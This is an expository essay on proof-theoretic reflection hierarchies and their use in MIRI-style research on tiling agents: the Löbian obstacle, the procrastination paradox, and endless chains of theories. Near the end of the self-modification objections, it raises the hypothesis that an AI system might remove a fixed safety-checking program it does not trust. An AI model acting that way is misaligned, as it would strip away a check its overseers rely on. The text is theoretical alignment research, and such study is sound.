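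The new theory can repeat PA's method from a higher starting point. It proves induction up to ε0 + 1, then up to ω^(ε0+1), then up to ω raised to that power, and so on. The limit of this sequence is ε1, the next ordinal after ε0 that satisfies ω^α = α. This is the new theory's proof-theoretic ordinal.

Pakhomov and Walsh prove that, for a closely related theory that can also refer to sets of numbers, α rounds of the corresponding reflection principle give the ordinal ε_α. According to *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (2019), their approach can be stated equivalently in terms of uniform reflection for arithmetic with the symbol X. The symbol is essential because reflection restricted to formulas without X adds only true sentences of arithmetic, which leave the ordinal at ε0.

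### Schmerl's formula

In 1979 Ulf Schmerl found an exchange rate between kinds of trust. A round of Πn reflection adds to a theory the axiom that its Πn theorems are true, so a round of Π1 reflection adds only consistency. Schmerl's formula is that

α rounds of Π(n+1) reflection over T prove the same Πn sentences as ω^α rounds of Πn reflection over T.

Schmerl proved this over PRA. Beklemishev (2003), in *Proof Theoretic Analysis by Iterated Reflection*, gives a more general version with the following hypotheses:

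- n and α are both at least 1.
- T extends EA, and an elementary computation can recognise its axioms.
- All of T's axioms are Π(n+1) sentences.
- α belongs to a suitable notation system chosen in advance.

The formula fails for α = 0, because zero rounds on the left would have to match ω^0 = 1 round on the right.

The simplest case, n = 1 and α = 1, shows where the ω comes from. One round of Π2 reflection over EA adds the axiom that EA is 1-consistent, meaning consistent with every true Π1 sentence. This implies that EA is consistent, so Con(EA) is a true Π1 sentence, and by 1-consistency EA + Con(EA) is consistent too. The consistency of EA + Con(EA) is another true Π1 sentence, so the argument repeats through every finite level. One round of Π2 reflection thus yields all ω rounds of consistency. The harder half of the proof uses cut elimination to show that it yields no Π1 sentences beyond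 those that follow from the ω rounds.

IΣ1 is a convenient example for the full formula. Leivant proved that it is one round of Π3 reflection over EA, and EA's axioms are simple enough for the formula to apply at every n.

1. With n = 2 and α = 1, one round of Π3 reflection proves the same Π2 sentences as ω rounds of Π2 reflection.
2. With n = 1 and α = ω, those ω rounds of Π2 reflection prove the same Π1 sentences as ω^ω rounds of consistency.

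Step 1 agrees with a theorem that Charles Parsons proved by other means. Ferreira's *A simple proof of Parsons' theorem* recounts that the provably total functions of IΣ1 are exactly the primitive recursive ones, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. EA can prove that exponentiation is total. The first round of Π2 reflection adds superexponentiation, which repeats exponentiation, and each later round adds a function that repeats the previous one. After ω rounds, the process covers every primitive recursive function.

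The 2003 paper uses Schmerl's formula to assign a theory a separate ordinal for each class Πn. *Conservativity spectra and generalized Ignatiev model* (2022) derives versions of the formula for classes beyond all the finite levels.

### PA as ε0 rounds of consistency

Applying the formula repeatedly reduces any finite level of reflection to rounds of consistency. Over EA, one round of Π2 reflection proves the same Π1 sentences as ω rounds of consistency, one round of Π3 reflection the same as ω^ω rounds, and one round of Π4 reflection the same as ω^(ω^ω) rounds. PA combines reflection at every finite level, so it proves the same Π1 sentences as ε0 rounds of consistency over EA.

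Freund reaches the corresponding result over PRA more directly. He turns each proof in PA into an infinite tree, using the ω-rule to infer a general claim from its infinitely many cases. Cut elimination then simplifies the tree while keeping its height below ε0. PRA cannot use the ω-rule, but a consistency assumption can replace it for Π1 sentences. If PRA proves that it can prove every case φ(n), then PRA + Con(PRA) proves the general claim. Each step up the tree therefore requires one more consistency assumption.

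In the other direction, PA can prove that each stage below ε0 of the tower over EA is consistent. PA proves that EA is 1-consistent, and therefore consistent with any set of true Π1 sentences. If all the stages below some point are consistent, their consistency statements are true Π1 sentences, so the next stage is consistent too. PA has enough induction to carry this argument up to any given ordinal below ε0.

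The tower over EA matches PA only on Π1 sentences, which are claims like "the software never does X". All the axioms the tower adds to EA are true Π1 sentences, so by the server argument they add no provably total functions. The tower therefore cannot prove that superexponentiation is total, which IΣ1 already proves. So two verifiers can prove the same claims about what software never does even when one can prove far more about what it eventually does.

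How much a certificate adds also depends on the theory it is added to. EA + Con(PA) reaches ε0 + 1 rounds of consistency over EA, just one more than PA. PA + Con(PA) reaches ε0·2, because PA's induction allows another ε0 rounds starting from Con(PA).

### Löb's theorem as a tool

Schmerl proved results about every level of a tower by reflexive induction, a method that Freund credits to Schmerl and Jean-Yves Girard. The method avoids induction along the tower's full height, which such proofs seem to require and which a weak theory such as EA lacks. Suppose a theory T proves that, for every α, if T proves that φ holds of everything below α, then φ holds of α. A short proof shows that T then proves φ for every α.

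1. Reason in T, and suppose that T proves "φ holds of every α".
2. Then for any particular α, T proves that φ holds of everything below α.
3. By the assumption about T, φ holds of α.
4. Since α was arbitrary, φ holds of every α.

T has now proved "if T proves that φ holds of every α, then φ holds of every α". By Löb's theorem, T proves that φ holds of every α.

In ordinary induction, one may assume that φ is true below α, but here one may assume only that T proves this. That is generally less useful, because T cannot prove that its own theorems are true. It is still enough to prove many facts about towers, because each level depends only on what the base theory can prove about the levels below.

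For example, suppose two laboratories build towers of consistency statements over EA along the same ordering, but write different programs to list the axioms. Assume EA proves that the two towers have the same theorems at every level below α. Then EA proves that each of those levels is consistent in one tower exactly when it is consistent in the other. At level α, each tower can therefore derive the other's axioms, so the two have the same theorems there too. By reflexive induction, they agree at every level. The laboratories need to agree on the ordering but can use different programs, provided EA can verify that both programs follow the rule for building the tower.

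Reflexive induction does not require the ordering to be a well-ordering. It can show how levels are related even in a tower with an infinite descent, but it does not show that any level is sound.

### What one more level is worth to an overseer

Suppose a laboratory's overseer reasons in PA, and the laboratory can strengthen it by adding levels of trust. The middle columns of the table show how many rounds of consistency or of Π2 reflection over EA each theory reaches.

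| Theory | Rounds of consistency | Rounds of Π2 reflection | Proof-theoretic ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | ε0 | ε0 | ε0 |
| PA plus one level of consistency | ε0·2 | ε0 | ε0 |
| PA plus a hundred levels of consistency | ε0·101 | ε0 | ε0 |
| PA plus "PA is 1-consistent" | ε0² | ε0·2 | ε0 |
| PA plus uniform reflection, including formulas with X | ε1 | ε1 | ε1 |

The slides *Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra* (Beklemishev, 2023) give the values for 1-consistency, stated for PA plus the Paris–Harrington principle. This principle is a statement about colourings of finite sets that is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. A laboratory that adds only consistency statements would need ε0 levels to match the Π1 theorems gained from that single axiom.

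This also shows why Schmerl's formula restricts the axioms of T. The restriction excludes PA because no fixed class Πn contains enough sentences to axiomatise it. If the formula applied to PA, one round of Π2 reflection over PA would add only as much strength as ω rounds of consistency over PA. But for each ordinal below ε0, PA proves induction up to that ordinal and can combine it with the new axiom to prove the consistency of all the stages up to it.

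The trust needed to certify a verifier also depends on how its rules are written. *Proof Theoretic Analysis by Iterated Reflection* describes a system that adds to PA a rule, due to Rohit Parikh, that allows φ to be inferred from "PA proves φ". Since PA is sound, the rule produces no new theorems. But the system's consistency is equivalent to that of PA_ω, the theory that combines all finite levels of the consistency tower over PA. An overseer that reasons in PA + Con(PA) can therefore certify PA but not the system with Parikh's rule, although both prove the same theorems.

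Stronger axioms need stronger grounds. People who accept PA because they think its axioms are true of the numbers have grounds for every row of the table. People who accept a theory only because nobody has found a contradiction in it have weaker grounds, and may not be able to safely add even one level of consistency. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but adding the axiom that it is consistent produces a contradiction, because that axiom implies Con(PA). If the starting theory is 1-consistent, every finite tower of consistency statements over it is consistent. A laboratory that plans to stack many levels therefore needs grounds for believing more than that the bottom theory is consistent. If it has grounds for believing the theory is 1-consistent, it can prove more by adding that as a single axiom than by adding the whole finite stack.

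## AI systems that must approve their successors, 2013

An AI system that rewrites its own code has to decide whether to trust its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They looked for an agent that could approve a successor built on the same principles, which could approve another, and so on without end. They called these "tiling agents" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* gives a broader definition, in which a set of properties tiles if, whenever an agent and its successor both have them, no self-modification will change them.

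### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent A0 controls the barriers at a railway crossing. The barriers stay down unless A0 raises them, and its goal G is that they are never up while a train passes. A0 reasons in a theory T0 and performs an action b only if T0 proves Safe(b), the sentence stating that b will not lead to a violation of G. In the 2013 paper, the corresponding condition is that the action either changes nothing of importance or achieves the goal.

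A0 can also build a successor A1, which reasons in T1 and performs b only if T1 proves Safe(b). Building A1 is itself an action, so A0 must first prove that it is safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule out having A0 predict each of A1's actions and prove them safe one at a time, because a successor whose every action A0 can predict is hardly more intelligent than A0. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Reasoning about agents whose exact actions one cannot predict later became known as Vingean reflection. A0 therefore needs a proof that covers all of A1's possible actions at once, such as the following.

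1. A1's program checks for a proof before it acts. So for every b, if A1 performs b, then T1 proves Safe(b).
2. For every b, if T1 proves Safe(b), then b is safe.
3. So for every b, if A1 performs b, then b is safe.
4. If A1 does nothing, the barriers stay down.
5. So building A1 is safe.

A0 derives lines 1 and 4 by inspecting A1's program and the barriers. Lines 3 and 5 follow from the lines above them. Line 2 is uniform reflection for T1, restricted to the formula Safe.

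Suppose T1 is the same theory as T0. If T0 proves line 2, then for each action b it proves "if T0 proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)". By Löb's theorem, T0 then proves Safe(b) for every b, including raising the barriers in front of a train. A sound theory cannot prove that this action is safe, so if T0 is sound, it does not prove line 2. The same argument applies if T1 is stronger than T0, because every proof in T0 is also a proof in T1.

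The obstacle concerns proofs that A0 has not seen. A0 could check each of A1's finished proofs, but not once A1 has replaced it.

### Successors with weaker theories

A0 can prove line 2 if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let R0 be PA, R1 be R0 + RFN(R0), R2 be R1 + RFN(R1), and R3 be R2 + RFN(R2), where RFN(T) is uniform reflection for T. If A0 uses R3, it can approve a successor that uses R2. That successor can approve one that uses R1, which can approve one that uses PA. After these three replacements, the current agent uses PA and can approve only successors that use weaker theories.

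The agents also lose some theorems with each replacement. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which may grow new copies of the damaged part after each cut. The player wins by removing every head. For any particular height, PA proves that the player always wins against hydras of that height, but it does not prove this for all heights at once. R1 proves the general claim, because uniform reflection for PA turns the separate theorems into a general one. An agent that uses R1 could therefore approve an action whose safety depends on the general claim, but its successor could not.

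Starting at a higher stage does not prevent the decline. R_ω combines all the finite stages. An agent that uses R_ω can approve a successor that uses R_n for any n, but it has to choose a particular n, which limits the number of later replacements. An agent that starts at stage ω·2 must choose a successor at some stage ω + k, and the chain reaches ω after k more replacements. Since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, the chain must end from any starting stage.

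A laboratory that expects few replacements might accept this. It could start at R_1000000, and after a million replacements the last agent would still use PA. But if the agent modifies itself once a second and uses up a round of reflection each time, a million rounds last less than twelve days.

### Endless chains

To avoid the countdown, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a chain of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each theory asserts that the next is sound:

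T_n = PA + RFN(T_(n+1)).

No theory in this chain has its own soundness as an axiom. The definition is circular, however, because each theory refers to the next and the references never reach a theory defined without reference to another. Stiennon, in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, describes how Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved at the institute's December 2013 workshop that such definitions have exactly one solution, in the sense that any two solutions have the same theorems. The diagonal lemma shows that a solution exists, and Löb's theorem shows that there is only one.

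Inconsistent theories satisfy the definition. If every T_n is inconsistent, then T_(n+1) proves every sentence, so RFN(T_(n+1)) implies every sentence and PA + RFN(T_(n+1)) is inconsistent, as the definition requires. The result rules out any other solution, so every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair puts a condition on each new axiom. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". In the repaired chain, T_n is PA plus every sentence of the form

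ψ(n) → R,

where R is one of the sentences in RFN(T_(n+1)).

If ZFC is consistent, every ψ(n) is true, and PA can confirm any particular one by a finite calculation. So T_n proves RFN(T_(n+1)), and A0 can approve a successor that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T2, and so on forever. The theories all contain PA, which limits how much strength the agents can lose. The repaired chain avoids the contradiction because PA does not prove Con(ZFC), the statement that ψ(n) holds for every n.

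T0 is consistent if ZFC is. Suppose T0 proves a contradiction. Then the proof uses a false axiom. The axioms of PA are true, so the false axiom must be one of the new ones, and it is false only if ψ(0) is true and T1 proves something false. The same reasoning about T1 shows that ψ(1) is true and T2 proves something false, and so on. So if T0 is inconsistent, every ψ(n) is true, which means that ZFC is consistent. ZFC can carry out this argument, and if T0 were inconsistent, ZFC could also check the contradiction. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

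But every theory in the chain proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let θ be the sentence "for every n, T_n proves that ZFC is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves θ. Each T_n contains PA, so T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves that ZFC is inconsistent.
2. T_n can argue that if ZFC is consistent, then ψ(n) is true, so whatever T_(n+1) proves is true, and therefore ZFC is inconsistent.
3. So T_n proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Since n was arbitrary, θ is true.

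PA can carry out these steps, so it proves that if θ is provable, then θ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves θ. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, the chain is consistent but unsound. An agent that uses T0 would expect a search for contradictions in ZFC to succeed eventually, and might approve a plan that depends on its success.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows how unsoundness could harm a whole chain of agents. The agents must press a button at least once, on any day. Agent A_n is in charge on day n and presses the button unless it finds a proof in its theory T_n that a later agent will. Each theory proves that the next is sound, so T_n supports the following argument.

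1. A_(n+1) will either press the button or leave it to a later agent.
2. It will leave the button only if it finds a proof in T_(n+1) that a later agent will press it.
3. Whatever T_(n+1) proves is true, so in that case a later agent will press the button.
4. Either way, some agent after A_n will press it.

A_n therefore does not press the button. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. The theories remain consistent, because no number of days without a press refutes the claim that somebody will press it later. The same argument applies to any endless chain of theories that a program can list, however they are constructed, if each theory proves that the next is sound for claims of the form "this will eventually happen".

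The failure does not depend on proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a version in which agents consult a reflective oracle. This device answers questions about how likely a program is to give some output, even when the program consults the same oracle. An agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and otherwise may do anything. Suppose the probability that agent i or a later one presses were below 1. The probability that an agent after i presses would also be below 1, so agent i would have to press, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore always answer 1. That answer leaves every agent free to do nothing, so the oracle can predict a press that never happens.

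Commenters on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that the paradox matters, because agents in a finite world cannot keep leaving the button to their successors forever. A last agent would have no successor to rely on and would have to press the button itself. One reply is that even in the infinite case, a person sees immediately that the way to get the button pressed is to press it. A theory that leaves this out has not captured how people reason, so it gives less assurance about how an AI system would reason. Another suggestion was to give very late actions almost no weight in the agents' goals, which might allow a proof that they act well.

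Engineers can often avoid the problem by setting deadlines. A railway, for example, would normally require the barriers to open within two minutes of a train's passing, rather than eventually. A finite calculation can settle whether the agents press the button by day 100, and a consistent theory proves nothing false about questions of this kind. The paradox is more serious for goals with no natural deadline.

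### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also present parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's idea for letting an agent approve a successor that uses exactly the same theory. Let T_κ be PA with an additional symbol κ, which stands for some natural number. For every formula φ, T_κ has the axiom

κ > 0 → (Pr_Tκ(φ) → φ′),

where φ′ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. The axioms do not say which number κ is. If κ is above zero, anything T_κ proves about κ is true of the number below it.

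The axioms can be shown by induction to be true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition "κ > 0" fails, so each new axiom is trivially true. If the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n, and this is all the axioms require when κ is n + 1.

In a simplified version of the barrier example, A0 and A1 both use T_κ. Each performs an action only if T_κ proves that the action is safe for κ steps, meaning that G is not violated within that time. Building A1 takes one step, during which the barriers stay down. A0 can prove that building A1 is safe for κ steps as follows.

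1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is above 0, A1 performs b only if T_κ proves that b is safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, b is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Together with the step spent on building A1, this makes κ steps.

Löb's theorem does not block this argument because A0 only has to prove that the conclusions of its successor, A1, hold for one step fewer than stated. Building A1 supplies the missing step. Because T_κ's theorems are true for every value of κ, someone reasoning about the agents from outside can conclude that the barriers are safe for any number of steps, and so forever.

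T_κ also avoids the procrastination paradox. Every theorem of T_κ that does not mention κ is true, so if T_κ proves that a later agent will press the button, one will. The weakness of T_κ is that κ has no clear meaning for the agent. T_κ cannot prove that κ is above zero, so an agent that uses it has grounds to trust its successor only on the condition that κ is above zero. The agent's designers, however, know that this condition can always be met. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not propose T_κ, or the chain that proves ZFC inconsistent, as a realistic account of what an agent should believe.

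### Objections to the obstacle's importance

Some critics compared the Löbian obstacle with undecidability. No algorithm can decide every interesting question about what arbitrary programs do, yet engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs. Similarly, an agent could choose a successor that is easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the crossing into finitely many groups and list every transition between groups that the new controller might cause. It could then check that no sequence of transitions leads to a group containing a state where the barriers are up and a train is on the crossing.

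This works for a controller with a fixed task, and Löb's theorem does not forbid it. But the obstacle concerns a specific kind of program that an agent might particularly want to build, one that makes its own decisions by searching for proofs in a theory as strong as the agent's. Undecidability is a different limit, on what one method can do for all programs. Requiring a safety proof for each modification does not remove the difficulty, because A0 and A1 already follow that rule, and the difficulty arises when A0 has to approve A1's future use of it.

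Critics asked why AI systems should need to prove that their reasoning is sound, since people predict their own behaviour without such a proof. Defenders of the research replied with the case of a simulated human brain that tries to improve itself through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Ordinary human judgment may be reliable enough for one such change but not for billions. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the brain's values, a billion changes would damage them about a thousand times. This is a reason to want a more reliable method than ordinary judgment, but it does not show that an agent must prove its own soundness.

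Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), objected that AI's recent success had come from shifting from logic to statistical learning. An agent that acts on proofs also has to assume how likely different environments are, so its proofs are only as reliable as those assumptions. The objection has force because current AI systems act without waiting for proofs, so the obstacle does not directly limit them.

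Replacing proof with belief does not automatically remove the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. In these logics, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, believes all the theorems of the logic, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it does. These assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem. Adding the assumption that the agent's knowledge is always true, or that it never believes a contradiction, then produces an inconsistency. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem. The inconsistency result also concerns an idealisation, since real systems, like people, do not believe every consequence of their beliefs. However, the idealisation is common in game theory, computer science and philosophy.

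Perhaps the most practical objection is that an AI system need not replace every part of itself. A laboratory could fix a small program that checks proofs in T0 and controls the barrier motors, and let the system rewrite everything else. New versions could search for proofs by any method, since the fixed program would reject invalid ones. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggests a similar division, in which the second agent may think but not act.

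A fixed top level avoids the obstacle because the system never has to approve a new one. It also commits the laboratory to T0 unless people replace it. Researchers who favour studying full self-modification raise two further concerns. A system that has no justification for trusting its own fixed part has a potential motive to remove it. A learned system may also contain processes that pursue their own improvements, and the laboratory would have to rule these out or contain them. Both concerns are reasons to secure the fixed program, but they do not show that the system must be able to certify its own replacement.

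### Approving a successor without proving it safe

Another objection is that an agent already trusts its theory when it acts on the theory's proofs. If A0 performs b because T0 proves Safe(b), it seems arbitrary for A0 to distrust A1 for doing the same. But this trust is hard to turn into a decision to approve A1. If the designers add T0's soundness to T0 as an axiom, they get a stronger theory that cannot prove its own soundness, so A0 still cannot approve a successor that uses the stronger theory. If they leave the axiom out, they have to change A0's rule for approving successors.

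A careless change makes the rule useless. Suppose A0 may perform b if T0 proves OK(b), where OK(b) means "b is safe, or T0 proves OK(b)". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a formula exists. T0 proves, from the definition, that if T0 proves OK(b), then OK(b) is true. By Löb's theorem, T0 therefore proves OK(b) for every action b, so the rule permits every action, safe or not.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 post by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, uses a small model to look for a better rule. A program X must answer whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can consult an oracle that correctly answers whether PA proves a sentence.

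A program that refuses all successors wins but can never be improved. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself also wins, but it rejects a copy with even a trivial change. If X accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner, X wins, but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from accepting itself.

If X accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", X will accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate. Suppose PA proves the sentence for some Y. X then accepts Y, and a winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too. The sentence is therefore true if PA proves it. PA can itself prove that implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence for every Y.

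Under the rule that cousin_it proposes, a program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. Program X accepts chocolate. It also accepts a program Y if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y. X accepts itself, since the condition is trivially true when Y is X, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

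X wins, by induction on the number of steps. It cannot lose within one step, because it says yes to chocolate. PA is sound, so no successor that X accepts can lose within one step, and therefore X cannot lose within two. Then its successors cannot lose within two steps either, so X cannot lose within three, and so on. Löb's theorem no longer makes the condition trivial. If X accepts Y and cannot lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n steps, which is weaker than the condition for acceptance.

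Under another rule in the post, proposed by a correspondent named Wei, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. The two rules differ, since cousin_it found a program that only the step-counting rule accepts.

*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post from the same month, compares approving a successor to cooperating with another AI system. In both cases, an agent wants assurance that another program will serve its goals, but cannot fully analyse a program as complex as itself. The rules in the chocolate model resemble strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When the players are programs that can read each other's code, refusing all successors is like always betraying, and accepting only exact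 copies is like cooperating only with exact copies of oneself.

In May 2025, James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* gave a simpler rule for the same model. It requires a proof that later successors will come with safety proofs, rather than a direct proof that they are all safe. A program X is called good if it says yes to chocolate and, for every successor Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good. This definition refers to itself only inside a statement about provability, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that it exists. Let B be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. Then B is good by definition, and T can easily prove this, so B accepts itself.

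Unlike the careless rule, this definition does not approve everything, because a program that refuses chocolate cannot be good. If T is sound, every successor that B accepts is good, so it says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good. The same holds for every later successor. B cannot complete this argument because T does not prove its own soundness, but B's designers can. They already rely on T's soundness when they let B act on proofs in T, so they need no further assumption to trust the whole chain.

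Payor notes that a similar idea had appeared 13 years earlier and describes the result as brittle. Suppose a program C accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is good. To accept C, B would need a proof in T that whenever T proves "T proves that Y is good", T does prove that Y is good. This is an instance of "if T proves it, it is true", which T generally cannot prove, by Löb's theorem. B therefore rejects C, although C is safe if T is sound.

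Allowing any number of nested proofs does not solve the problem. A successor might then accept Y because T proves that some number of nested proofs would establish that Y is good, without proving which number. Before approving that successor, B would have to show that whenever T proves such a number exists, it does exist. Löb's theorem blocks this too.

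## An endless sound chain for one kind of goal, December 2013

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain, every agent could approve a successor, but every theory proved that ZFC is inconsistent. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a chain without this defect. Each theory proves only the next one's consistency, which is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Logicians already knew that endless chains of this kind exist, a result Pakhomov and Walsh credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. Christiano and Fallenstein designed theirs for agents that approve successors.

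### The construction

As in the earlier chain, let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines the theories by

T_n = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(T_(n+1))).

Each theory adds a single axiom to PA. For example, T7 has the axiom "if ψ(7), then T8 is consistent". The number 7 does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, and PA can verify this with a finite check, so PA proves ψ(7). T7 therefore proves Con(T8). If ZFC is consistent, the same check succeeds for every other number, so every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent.

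The condition ψ(n) is essential. Without it, inconsistent theories would fit the definition, as they did in the first version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, and the uniqueness theorem that Stiennon describes would rule out any other solution. That theorem counts a sequence as a solution only if PA can prove that the sequence fits the definition at every n. With the condition, PA could prove this of the inconsistent sequence only by proving "for every n, PA proves ψ(n)". PA would then also prove that if PA is consistent, so is ZFC. Since ZFC proves Con(PA), it would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

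### If the first contradiction had code 3

Suppose ZFC were inconsistent and the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction were 3. (The code of a real proof would be vastly larger.) Then ψ(0), ψ(1) and ψ(2) would be true, ψ(3) would be false, and PA could check all four.

- T3 is PA, because PA refutes the condition in its extra axiom.
- T2 is PA + Con(T3), which is PA + Con(PA).
- T1 is PA + Con(T2), so it adds the consistency of PA + Con(PA).
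- T0 is PA + Con(T1).

These are the first stages of the consistency progression in reverse order, so T0 is PA_3. If the first contradiction had code N instead, T0 would be PA_N.

The chain would break at T3, which is just PA. T4 contains PA, so PA cannot prove that T4 is consistent. But the theories up to the break would all be sound, because they are finite stages of a progression that starts from PA.

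### Why the theories are consistent and sound

Fallenstein's consistency proof applies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to this imagined case.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest code N of a contradiction, and T0 is PA_N.
2. ZFC proves that every finite stage of the progression is consistent, so T0 is consistent.
3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent". Equivalently, it proves "if T0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
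4. Now step outside ZFC, and suppose that T0 really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by step 3 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC is inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T0 is too, and so are all the later theories. If T_(n+1) were inconsistent, T_n would prove that it is, while also proving Con(T_(n+1)), so T_n would be inconsistent. Repeating this argument for each earlier theory would show that T0 is inconsistent.

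The extra axiom of T_n is true because T_(n+1) is consistent, and the other axioms are those of PA, so T_n is sound. In the earlier chain, the axioms asserted that the next theory was sound, so the consistency of all the theories was not enough to make the axioms true.

The argument showing that every theory in the earlier chain proves ZFC inconsistent also fails here. It relied on each theory accepting whatever the next one proves. "ZFC is inconsistent" is a Σ1 sentence, since it asserts that a certain proof exists, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences. So T_n cannot derive that ZFC is inconsistent merely from the fact that T_(n+1) is consistent and proves it.

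Adding the condition ψ(n) does not make every chain sound. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a forum post, attaches it to axioms that describe truth for the later levels of a chain of languages. The post considers an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all later ones are false. The resulting theory proves every sentence false. But each sentence is true if all later ones are false, so the theory is unsound.

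### Why PA cannot prove every link at once

For each particular n, PA can prove that T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)). Let D be the statement that T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)) for every n. The obvious proof of D would first establish ψ(n) for every n, but that amounts to Con(ZFC), which PA cannot prove. Fallenstein notes that Löb's theorem rules out every other proof. To see why, suppose that PA proves D, and let I be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent".

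1. Suppose PA proves I. Every T_n contains PA, so every T_n proves that T_(n+1) is inconsistent.
2. By D, every T_n also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. So every T_n is inconsistent, which means that I is true.

PA can carry out both steps, so it proves that if I is provable, then I is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I. But I is false if ZFC is consistent, and PA proves no false sentences. So PA does not prove D.

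The argument does not use the chain's particular axioms. Pakhomov and Walsh prove more generally that if EA can prove that each theory in a computably listed sequence of extensions of EA proves the consistency of the next, then the first theory is inconsistent.

### Goals that pass down the chain

Suppose agent A_n controls a railway crossing and reasons in T_n. To approve A_(n+1), it must prove that for every action b, if T_(n+1) proves Safe(b), then b is safe. If the goal is that the barriers are never up while a train passes, Safe(b) is a Π1 claim. A consistent theory proves no false Π1 claims, because a finite calculation would expose the violation. A_n can therefore derive the required implication from Con(T_(n+1)). So A0 can approve A1, which can approve A2, and so on forever.

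Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world". This is a Π1 goal if a bounded calculation can settle whether the world is destroyed before time t. A bounded calculation could do this if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before t.

The chain can also work for agents that maximise reward. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action and an untrusted component that may propose a better one. The agent takes the proposed action only if the component proves that its expected total reward is at least as high as the default's. Later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite.

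Suppose the expected reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, the remaining weights add up to 1/1024. If the proposed action has a weighted total of 0.6 by then and the default has 0.7, later rewards cannot close the gap. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions, any false claim that a proposed action is at least as good as the default can be refuted this way after finitely many steps. The claim is therefore Π1, and an agent that uses T_n can trust a later agent's proof of it. The claim that an action is strictly better is Σ1, so consistency alone does not justify trusting a proof of it.

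Consistency is also not enough for the goal "every request is eventually answered". If T_(n+1) wrongly proved that a server meets this goal, some request would never be answered, and no finite calculation would reveal the mistake. T_(n+1) is sound, so it proves no such falsehoods, but T_n cannot prove that it proves none. If T_n could, it could also prove that PA, which T_(n+1) contains, is 1-consistent. Since T_n is PA plus a Π1 axiom, it would then prove its own consistency.

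The missing trust lets A0 avoid the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for its successors because it trusts their proofs that somebody will press it. A0 cannot rely on T1 for claims of this kind, so the argument for waiting fails and A0 presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares make a similar point about an agent that reasons in ZFC, which presses the button itself because the Löbian obstacle stops it from approving an unchanged successor.

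### What each successor loses

T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) proves, because the extra axiom of T_(n+1) is a Π1 sentence and T_n proves that any Π1 sentence provable in T_(n+1) is true. T_n also proves Con(T_(n+1)), which T_(n+1) cannot prove. Each replacement agent therefore loses at least one theorem and gains none.

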